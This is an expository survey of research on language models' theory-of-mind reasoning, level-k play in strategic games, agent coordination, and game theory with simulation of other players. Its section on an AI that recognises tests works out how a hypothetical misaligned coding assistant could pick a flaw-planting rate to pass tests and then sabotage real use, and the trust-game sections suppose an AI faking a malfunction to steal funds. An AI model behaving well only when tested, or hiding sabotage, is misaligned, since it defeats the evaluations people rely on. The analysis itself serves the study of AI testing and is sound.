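In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning often does not help models track nested beliefs. They compared five reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning modes of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) with four that answer without long reasoning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary modes of the two Qwen models). On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 per cent at its highest. On fourth-order questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 19.6 per cent right, while DeepSeek-V3 got 60.8 per cent, but o3 beat GPT-4o by 46.7 to 38.3 per cent.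 On two tests with shallower questions, changing o3's reasoning effort made almost no difference.

A moderate amount of reasoning did help. Step-by-step prompting raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 52.5 to 64.7 per cent in its ordinary mode. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1 per cent with its normal reasoning and 70.6 per cent when Gong and colleagues made it answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning. They conclude that long deliberation about other people's beliefs adds noise and can overwrite a correct first impression.

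Part of this may simply be due to a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped most outputs at 2,048 tokens, or a little over 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have run out of space before reaching an answer. This would also explain why stopping a model early and asking for its answer improved the results. The limit can't explain every error, because Gong and colleagues also found real mistakes in the models' reasoning, such as assuming that a character knew about a move made after he had left the room. Hi-ToM's conflicting answer keys also make its fourth-order scores hard to interpret.

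De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, as well as Claude with and without its reasoning mode. Nearly every model got full marks on classic false-belief stories, so these revealed little about the effect of reasoning. On new stories designed to mislead models that rely on familiar patterns, Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why.

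De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning helps models use the abilities they already have more reliably, but does not give them new ones. Reasoning did not help with every story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns, but every model treated this as a standard false-belief test and predicted that he would look on the chest. The study used few stories, so its scores are rough estimates.

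Other benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues cite suggest that reasoning can replace one kind of error with another. On a reworded version of ToMi, o3-mini scored 64.0 per cent overall at both low and high effort. But with more effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent when a character held a false belief and fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent when the belief was true. It seems to have attributed false beliefs too often. The larger model o1 improved from 67.8 to 73.0 per cent overall with more effort. Its accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.0 per cent for true beliefs and fell only from 98.5 to 97.0 per cent for false ones.

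The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that some reasoning helps, and the evidence that long reasoning does harm comes mainly from tests on Hi-ToM with a tight limit on output length. With extended reasoning, the newer models in You and colleagues' experiments averaged 60.5 per cent on HopToM's fourth-order questions and 57.9 per cent on its fifth-order ones, roughly three times their scores under direct prompting. Using extended reasoning to write HopTrace's list of events raised these scores to 83.2 and 85.8 per cent, and the model had to do this reasoning only once per story.

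## How deeply language models reason about other players, and what mismatched depth does

A language model that can describe what one person thinks another is thinking may still choose its own moves without considering the other players. Researchers therefore test how deeply models reason about others when they act by having them play games in which the best move depends on what the other players will do.

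### Guessing two thirds of the average

The best-known of these is the game introduced earlier, in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Starting from the average random guess of 50, each level of reasoning multiplies the guess by two thirds, so a level-*k* player guesses

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which is 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 0 to 3.

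In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, a player can expect the others to be at a mixture of lower levels. In an example from *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), a level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

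The winning guess in this game depends on how deeply the other players reason, so thinking further ahead than everyone else does not win. According to *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), first guesses averaged 36.73 in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 laboratory experiment and 18.91 in a contest in the *Financial Times*. The winning number was therefore 24.5 in the first case, where a level-2 guess comes closest, and 12.6 in the second, where a level-3 guess does. The equilibrium guess of 0 is far from both. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), players can ignore what others will guess only when there are two of them, because the lower number then always wins.

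*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play this game against the recorded guesses of real people, and showed the models the averages from earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, did best, each winning 17 per cent of sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 10 per cent and GPT-5.4 8 per cent. Whether these rates are good depends on group size, since an average player in a group of ten would win 10 per cent of the time. Some of the stronger models may have reasoned too many steps ahead for their opponents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which frontier models guessed about 18, while people averaged 37. An average of 37 would make the winning number about 25.

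### Games in which every depth gives a different move

Papers have discussed the two-thirds game for decades, so a model may just remember how to play it. In many other games, players at different levels can make the same move, so the move doesn't reveal a player's level. Suppose two players each claim some of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims the remaining three, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of three, also claims seven.

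In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built four games in which each level of reasoning from 0 to 9 leads to a different move. In one, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player also gets a bonus of 24 points for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for choosing exactly 1 less. A level-0 player chooses 70. A level-1 player chooses 68, the best reply to 70, which earns 92 points. A level-2 player chooses 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

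When the best choices at successive levels of reasoning follow a simple pattern, a model could notice it after two steps and continue it without thinking about the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar's ring game guards against this by breaking the pattern. Five players sit in a circle and each choose a number from 1 to 20. They earn that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's and 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. The best choices at successive levels begin 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump to 18. If both neighbours choose 11, continuing the pattern to 8 earns 18 points, while choosing 18 earns 21.

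Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. These are the percentages of moves at exactly the right level:

| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three models | Shown past moves: all four models |
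|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49.0 | 88.5–91.0 | 80.5–90.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 | 87.5–92.5 | 10.0–18.0 |
| Nash demand game | 49.0 | 83.5–88.0 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Ring game | 41.1 | 71.1–86.7 | 55.0–65.6 |

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the players' written reasoning without seeing their moves and noted what each player expected its opponent to do. When the players knew the opponent's level, their moves matched these stated expectations at almost every depth. This consistency doesn't show that the reasoning produced the moves.

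Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred by stopping too soon. Its individual steps were correct, but from level 5 onwards it usually played one level too low. That is also where the prompts stop describing how the opponent thinks and simply name a level. Sonnet may have misread the task and played at the named level instead of one above it, in which case the errors don't show a limit on its depth.

The very low scores in the last column probably come more from the marking than from the models. Zhang and Sarkar count a move as correct only if it is the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, but a sensible player also allows for the opponent's other possible moves. In their Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand gets 80 per cent of it and the other player gets nothing. Under the formula that generated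 the past moves, a level-4 opponent demands 16 slightly less than half the time, and its other demands are usually a little lower. Against this opponent, the "correct" reply of 15 earns about 5.6 on average, while a demand of 12 earns about 8.9. In the all-pay auction, where both players pay their bids, allowing for the opponent's other moves typically raises the best bid by one. Between 78 and 90 per cent of the models' bids in that game were within one level of the target.

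### Players that do not adjust

Each round of a repeated game gives players evidence about their opponents. Teo argues that language models make little use of this evidence and instead pick a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and stick to it.

He tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds game, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread out. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest always guessed 44.4. A guess reveals a player's depth only if the starting point is known. The largest model's guess is less than one step of reasoning if it started from 50, but two steps if it started from 100, because 44.4 is two thirds of two thirds of 100.

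Teo's main evidence comes from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each of the four. People typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and, in the data Teo used, then cut back by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, at every model size. The largest model did adjust its contribution about as strongly as people do when Teo told it the others' average contribution. So it could respond to the other players, but it did not revise its play over the rounds. It contributed more in games with no fixed end than in games with one, but when told that a round was the last, it almost always contributed its usual amount.

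Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found much the same with eleven models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Seven contributed more at the end of a similar game than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Some of the models' behaviour had nothing to do with the other players. For example, listing the two possible moves in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

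These games measure willingness to cooperate as well as depth of reasoning. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4, so in the last round a selfish player should contribute nothing whatever the others do, and can work this out without modelling them. The finding also may not apply to stronger models, since Teo cites a larger benchmark in which more capable models defected in the last round.

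### Reasoning or following a trend

Even a model that improves with experience may only be extrapolating from past results rather than reasoning about other players. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations using GPT-5 and Qwen3-Plus. In each round of their game, 50 agents see a price and decide whether to join a project. An agent that joins receives its private value, plus a fixed amount for every participant, minus the price.

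Suppose an agent's private value is 30, the price is 36 and each participant adds 0.25. If the agent expects 20 participants including itself, joining is worth 30 + 5 − 36 = −1. If it expects 30, joining is worth 1.5. It therefore has to predict the others, who are predicting it. In equilibrium, turnout depends only on the current price, so the order in which prices appear should make no difference. Liu and colleagues presented the same six prices either in a steady trend or in an order that jumped between high and low. The table gives the typical gap between GPT-5's turnout and the equilibrium, in agents out of 50:

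| Order of prices | Added per participant | No history | Last 3 rounds shown | Last 6 rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.25 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Rising | 0.75 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Jumping, with shrinking swings | 0.25 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Jumping, with shrinking swings | 0.75 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Jumping, with growing swings | 0.25 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of history largely disappears without a trend, so the models are probably extrapolating. The fourth row supports this, but the last row does not, because seeing three past rounds helped more when prices jumped around than when they rose.

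The "no history" column is also puzzling. These agents saw only the current price, so the order should not have affected them, yet the gap ranges from 6.2 to 17.2 when each participant adds 0.25. Something besides the history must have varied a great deal between the runs. The equilibrium is the right benchmark only if the other 49 agents play it. If they don't, past turnout is good evidence of what they will do next, and an agent that reasons carefully about them should use it.

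### Why two equally deep agents collide

Extra depth can hurt even when two agents have the same goal. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu and colleagues built agents of depth 0, 1 and 2 from Llama 3.3 70B. As before, a depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, and a deeper agent assumes its partner reasons one level below it.

In their simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. They play 15 rounds, so the highest possible score is 75, and each sees only what its partner did in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A:

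- A depth-0 agent expects its partner to stay on A, so it switches to B.
- A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays on A.
- A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay on A, so it switches to B.

Two depth-1 agents therefore stay on A forever, each expecting the other to move. If each agent has depth 0 or 2, both switch to B, then both switch back, and they never separate. But if one agent has depth 1 and the other has depth 0 or 2, the depth-1 agent stays while the other switches, and they score in every round.

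Mu and colleagues also tested a version in which agents see how often their partner has chosen each option, and three tasks with more steps. In the first two tasks, agents cross a small grid to reach their own targets without blocking each other. The second grid is narrower, so one agent has to step aside. In the third task, based on the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. The table averages over which agent took which role. The last three columns give the number of steps needed. Failures count as the maximum number of steps, which is 30 on the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

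| Depths | Points, last move visible | Points, totals visible | First grid | Narrow grid | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

The pair with depths 0 and 1 does as well as the pair with depths 1 and 2, and slightly better in the kitchen. So the benefit comes from the agents behaving differently in a situation that looks the same to both, not from depth itself. In the A-or-B game, the agents don't have to be exactly one level apart. A depth-3 agent would stay on A like a depth-1 agent, so it would coordinate perfectly with a depth-0 partner. A rule agreed beforehand, such as "the agent with the lower serial number switches", would work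 just as well and require no modelling.

### Estimating a partner's depth

An agent that meets a stranger has no agreed rule to follow and does not know how deeply the stranger reasons. Mu and colleagues therefore designed an agent that works out its partner's depth during play, using a method called learning from expert advice. The agent simulates three possible partners, with depths 0, 1 and 2. In each round, it chooses one of their predictions and makes the move that fits it best. It then sees its partner's actual move and counts a mistake against every simulated partner whose prediction was wrong.

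Mu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing between the simulated partners' predictions. "Follow the leader" always uses the partner with the fewest mistakes so far. "Hedge" picks a partner at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The weights start out equal, and each mistake multiplies a partner's weight by about 0.37. If two of the three partners have made one mistake each and the third has made none, Hedge picks the third with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 58 per cent. If those two have made two mistakes each, the probability rises to 79 per cent.

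Researchers judge such methods by their regret, which is the number of extra mistakes compared with always trusting whichever predictor turns out to be best. After *T* rounds with *N* predictors, the bounds that Mu and colleagues cite are

$$O(\log T) \text{ for follow the leader}, \qquad O\big(\sqrt{T \log N}\big) \text{ for Hedge.}$$

The first holds only when the partner behaves consistently, while the second is a worst-case bound. With three predictors and a constant factor of 1, Hedge's bound is about 4 mistakes in 15 rounds and about 105 in 10,000, so the share of rounds lost to learning becomes negligible only in long games. The bound also normally requires a penalty suited to the length of the game, but Mu and colleagues kept it fixed. If none of the three simulated partners resembles the real one, predictions can be poor even when regret is low.

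Both methods worked well with partners of fixed depth. Follow the leader scored 75 with partners of depth 0 or 2 and 70 with a partner of depth 1. The 5-point difference comes from the first round, when the agent assumes that its partner has depth 0, stays where it is and collides with a partner that does the same.

But two follow-the-leader agents scored 0 together. Each first expects the other to switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other has depth 1 and will stay again, so both switch. By then every simulated partner has made one mistake, so the cycle starts again. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random choices eventually differ.

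The method needs more computation than reasoning at a single depth. Simulating a partner of depth *k* takes *k* + 1 decisions, so the agent simulates up to six decisions before making its own. This is manageable because each simulated agent considers only one model of its partner. However, the benefit over simpler methods may be small. When Mu and colleagues paired different kinds of agents in *Overcooked*, the better version of the adaptive agent needed 48.1 steps on average, while a conventionally trained agent that used no language model needed 49.1.

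Matching depths also matters less when coordination is easier and the agents are less predictable. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matrix game and made the model's choices more random. Pairs with depths 0 and 2 then averaged about 65 points, while pairs with depths 1 and 2 averaged about 54. Two players choosing at random would average 50. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

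### Partners who plan different distances ahead

Agents can also differ in how many moves ahead they search. *Toward Capability-Aware Cooperation for Decentralized Planning*, by Jin, Hong and Rinard, shows that this can cause similar failures even when both agents share a goal and see everything. In one task, two planners take turns moving a single figure on a board. They lose 2 points for each turn that ends on a fire tile, and a wall of fire separates the figure from coins worth 100 points each. Two experts that search 20 moves ahead cross the wall and earn 1,490 points. Two novices that search only 2 moves ahead don't look far enough to reach the coins, so they stay out of the fire and score 0. An expert paired with a novice scores −20, because the expert steps into the fire, expecting its partner to continue, and the novice steps back out, ten times in a row.

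In another task, two agents meet in a narrow tunnel. The best plan is for one to give way so the other can reach more valuable coins. Two experts earn 90 points and two novices earn 4, but a novice and an expert block each other and earn nothing.

In Jin and colleagues' solution, the expert estimates how far ahead its partner can see. After each of the partner's moves, the expert checks which search depths would make that move sensible. It then discounts each future reward according to how likely it is that the partner can see that far. This adds negligible computation because the expert can reuse the search it has already done. With this change, the mixed pair scores −2 in the fire task and 4 in the tunnel. The expert stops working against its partner after a single turn, but it does so by giving up the better plan. To get the 1,490 points, it would have to make the novice understand that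 there are coins behind the fire, and the planners in these tasks can't communicate.

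## Paying to find out whether a partner will cooperate

The expert planner in Jin and colleagues' tasks has to watch its partner move to work out how far ahead the partner can see. If the partner is a program, an agent may be able to run a copy of it and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player may give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn the other's move, and then makes the best reply. Because this amount is included in the payoffs, game theory can predict when a player will choose to simulate.

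### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in an account that earns no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Once Alice trusts the AI, Bobble gains more if the AI defects, so she declines the offer and neither of them earns anything.

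Bobble then shares part of the AI's code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, and hire it only if it cooperates there. The payoffs in thousands of dollars are (Alice's first):

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate. Simulating would then be a waste of money, so Alice would trust blindly, and Bobble would go back to defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. Let *q* be the probability that the AI defects. Blind trust and simulation are worth the same to Alice when

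$$25(1-q) - 100q = 25(1-q) - 7,$$

so *q* is 0.07. Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose that she otherwise trusts blindly. Cooperating always earns Bobble 25, while defecting earns 150 if she does not check and nothing if she does. These are equal when

$$25 = 150(1-s),$$

so *s* is five sixths. Alice earns $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. The other $8,750 of the possible profit is lost, about two thirds of it on simulations and the rest on deals that Alice calls off. She still loses her savings about 1.2 per cent of the time, when she trusts blindly and the AI defects.

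The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If Bobble's AI defects at least 72 per cent of the time, checking is not worth $7,000 to Alice, so she walks out. Bobble then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

### What happens when the price changes

If simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, the same calculation gives a defection rate of *c*/100 and an average payoff to Alice of 25 − 1.25*c*.

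| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83.3% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83.3% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83.3% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $20,000 | 20% | 83.3% | $0 | $25,000 |

Above $20,000, Alice would lose money on average, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears and she walks out.

Alice's rate of checking depends only on how tempted Bobble is to defect, so she does not check more often when checking gets cheaper. If the AI could steal only $50,000, checking half the time would be enough to deter it. A lower price does reduce defection, and Alice gets the whole benefit. Bobble gains a great deal from making its AI easy enough to simulate that the price falls below $20,000, but nothing from lowering the price further.

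Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. As the cost of simulation changes, the simulating player's strategy stays constant and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium switches to a different type.

### Which games get better and which get worse

If someone paid Alice to simulate Bobble, she would always do it. Bobble would then in effect move first, with Alice seeing its action before she replied, so it would commit to the action that earns it the most given her reply. In the trust game, this means Bobble always cooperates. The cooperative equilibrium approaches this outcome as the cost of simulation falls towards zero.

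A low simulation cost can also make a game easier to solve. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, but if the payoffs contain no ties or similar coincidences and the simulation cost is low enough, an algorithm can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Each player then randomises between at most two actions, as Alice and Bobble do. The cost must be below the first value at which the equilibrium changes in kind, which may be very low in some games. When payoffs can tie, solving a game with simulation can be as hard as solving any other game.

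Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. They prove that, barring certain ties, if simulation takes little enough from the simulator's payoff, every such game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation.

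Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it. Take this game, in which Ann picks a row, Ben picks a column and Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for Ben, so Ann plays Down and gets 2. But if Ben expects her to simulate him, he can choose Right, knowing that she will see this and reply with Up. This raises his payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers hers from 2 to 1.

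In another example, cheap simulation leaves both players worse off. Two partners could start a business that would earn each of them 100, with the profits locked behind a four-letter password that only one of them knows. The other would not risk a guess, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong one means jail. But if he could cheaply simulate his partner, he could learn the password and take the money. His partner foresees this and refuses to start the business. There is no simple test for whether simulation will help, because deciding whether it adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one is NP-hard.

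### An AI that randomises

These results assume, perhaps unrealistically, that Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. Language models usually sample their answers, so unless Alice can also copy the random numbers, she can use a copy to estimate how often the AI defects but can't be sure what it will do this time.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that simulation no longer helps in the plain trust game when the simulator learns only the probabilities of its partner's actions. Instead of an AI that always cooperates, Bobble could submit one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice, having simulated it, would still hire it. Bobble can keep lowering the rate to 80 per cent, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the AI. But then she can never earn back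 the cost of simulating, so she stops doing it, and the outcome is the same as if simulation were not available.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the AI partially, for example by keeping her money where it earns less but is harder to steal. The 2024 paper uses these payoffs, again in thousands of dollars:

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
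| AI cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| AI defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If the AI's cooperation rate falls below about 88 per cent, Alice switches from full to partial trust, which costs Bobble money. Bobble therefore sets the rate at 88 per cent, where full trust still earns Alice about $5,900. When simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble submits this AI 92 per cent of the time and an AI that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. On average, she earns about $3,400 and Bobble about $17,200.

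In the password example, less accurate prediction lets the business go ahead, because a partner who picks the password at random is safe from a simulator who learns only the probability of each choice. Deciding whether this weaker kind of simulation improves a game is NP-hard.

### Choosing what to commit to

If Alice could see the probabilities for free in the original trust game, Bobble's best commitment would be an AI that cooperates exactly 80 per cent of the time. On average, Bobble would earn $50,000 and Alice would earn nothing. She would then be indifferent between trusting and walking out. Theorists usually assume, as *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) does, that an indifferent player picks the option the committing player prefers. Bobble could also offer 81 per cent, so that Alice would do better by trusting.

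Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that a player can find the best commitment against a single known opponent in polynomial time. For each of the opponent's possible replies, the method uses a linear program to find the commitment that earns the player the most among those that make that reply the opponent's best. It then picks the best of these commitments. For Bobble this takes two linear programs, one for "trust" and one for "walk out".

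With several possible types of opponent, the problem becomes NP-hard. A commitment has to be judged by how every type would reply, and the types may reply differently. With 30 types and three possible replies each, this method has to consider about 200 trillion combinations. The difficulty also depends on how much there is to decide. If Bobble only has to choose a cooperation rate, it can try the rate at which each type of customer changes its reply, since the best rate is always one of these. This shortcut isn't available to a security robot that has to spread its patrols over many routes without knowing which kind of burglar it faces.

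Approximation does not help much in the worst case. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that, with n types, it is NP-hard to guarantee noticeably more than 1/n of the best possible payoff. If payoffs are never negative, a player can guarantee 1/n by considering only the most valuable type.

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) considers a player who can commit to a strategy and also promise payments, when there is uncertainty about that player's own type. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard if the player must choose a fixed action for each type, but takes polynomial time if it may randomise. Randomising therefore makes this problem easier, although it undermines simulation in the trust game.

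### When both agents see the simulation

Alice simulates Bobble's AI, but nobody simulates Alice. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider games in which both players are simulated. Suppose two AI agents, Ann and Ben, watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it once. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, the real agents know that they are real because they have just watched a simulation, so they still defect.

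The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on down. To stop this going on forever, the device refuses to start each new simulation with some small probability, such as 1 per cent. An agent that is about to move now cannot tell whether it is real or whether someone is watching it from the level above. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone), an agent that defects gets 4 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect too, so the real outcome is worth 1. With a probability *p* that each further simulation runs, cooperating is at least as good when

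$$3 \ge 4(1-p) + p,$$

or when *p* is at least one third. This is the condition found earlier for the repeated game, and the paper proves that the two settings are equivalent in general. Joint simulation therefore also has the drawbacks of repetition. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, one agent may be able to hold out for an unfair split, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels if everyone knows the maximum number of simulations and the device is certain to reach it.

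### An AI that recognises the test

All of these schemes fail if a simulated agent can tell it is in a simulation. Bobble's AI could then cooperate in the sandbox and steal the real money, and Alice's $7,000 would buy her nothing. Bobble could also give her fake code, or change the code after she has checked it.

In simple settings, it is easy to hide the difference between a simulation and the real interaction. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each give a trusted third party a small program that reads a list of numbers and returns the amount to donate. Neither program can detect whether its answer will move real money. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

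In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out what people can learn from testing an AI that plans around the tests. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never writes insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned and wants to plant security flaws. If a misaligned AI had a fixed 1 per cent chance of planting a flaw each time it was used, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

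A strategic AI that cannot tell tests from real use would choose its own rate *p* to maximise the number of flaws it can expect to plant:

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

The misaligned AI's best rate for planting flaws is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it passes all the tests 37 per cent of the time and then plants about ten flaws. After a clean record, the company should still think there is a 27 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned. But without the tests, the AI would have planted 10,000 flaws. These figures assume that it gets no value from honest work. By the paper's formula, if it values a secure piece of code even a thousandth as much as a planted flaw, its best plan is never to plant one.

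If the AI can always recognise a test, it behaves well in all 1,000 and the company learns nothing. If it can only sometimes tell, the value of more tests depends on whether the clearest signs appear in real use or in the tests. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign, such as a payment that actually clears, the AI can behave well until it sees one, and adding more tests will not catch it. If instead the tests often contain unmistakable signs that they are tests, an AI that sees none has reason to think it is in real use. It may then defect in one of the more realistic tests, so running more tests helps.

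Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. These results don't show whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The ability is already causing practical problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

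### Judging a partner by its conduct

An agent that cannot run its partner's code, or doubts the result, can still learn from how the partner behaves. Watching also takes resources, but in repeated dealings an agent can save some of them by checking less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as reduced monitoring and finds that it promotes cooperation when agents make mistakes at a moderate rate.

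Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that uses a partner's actions to infer what the partner values. It chooses actions to maximise

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \ne i} B_{ij} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of another player and $B_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to that player being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It therefore cares about others to the extent that it thinks they care about others in the same way.

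Suppose that Ben, a Bayesian Reciprocator, can give up 1 so that Ann gains 3. He does so if 3*B* is more than 1, which means he thinks the chance that she is like him is more than one in three. The same threshold applies in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, whatever he expects her to do. He starts by putting that chance at 50 per cent, so he cooperates at first. Assume that he gives a 25 per cent chance to Ann being selfish (caring only about her own payoff) and 25 per cent to her being altruistic (always valuing his payoff as much as hers), and that everyone makes the wrong move 5 per cent of the time.

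| What Ann does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives, with no history between them | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Keeps, with no history between them | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Keeps, after Ben kept | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Gives, after Ben kept | 9% | 5% | 86% |

If Ann keeps her money without provocation, Ben concludes that she is probably selfish and stops giving. If she keeps it just after he kept his, he treats it as a fair response. To tell these cases apart, he needs to know what she believed about him, which again raises the problem of nested beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue against using a fixed number of nested models for this, because the computation grows exponentially and the resulting beliefs are unstable.

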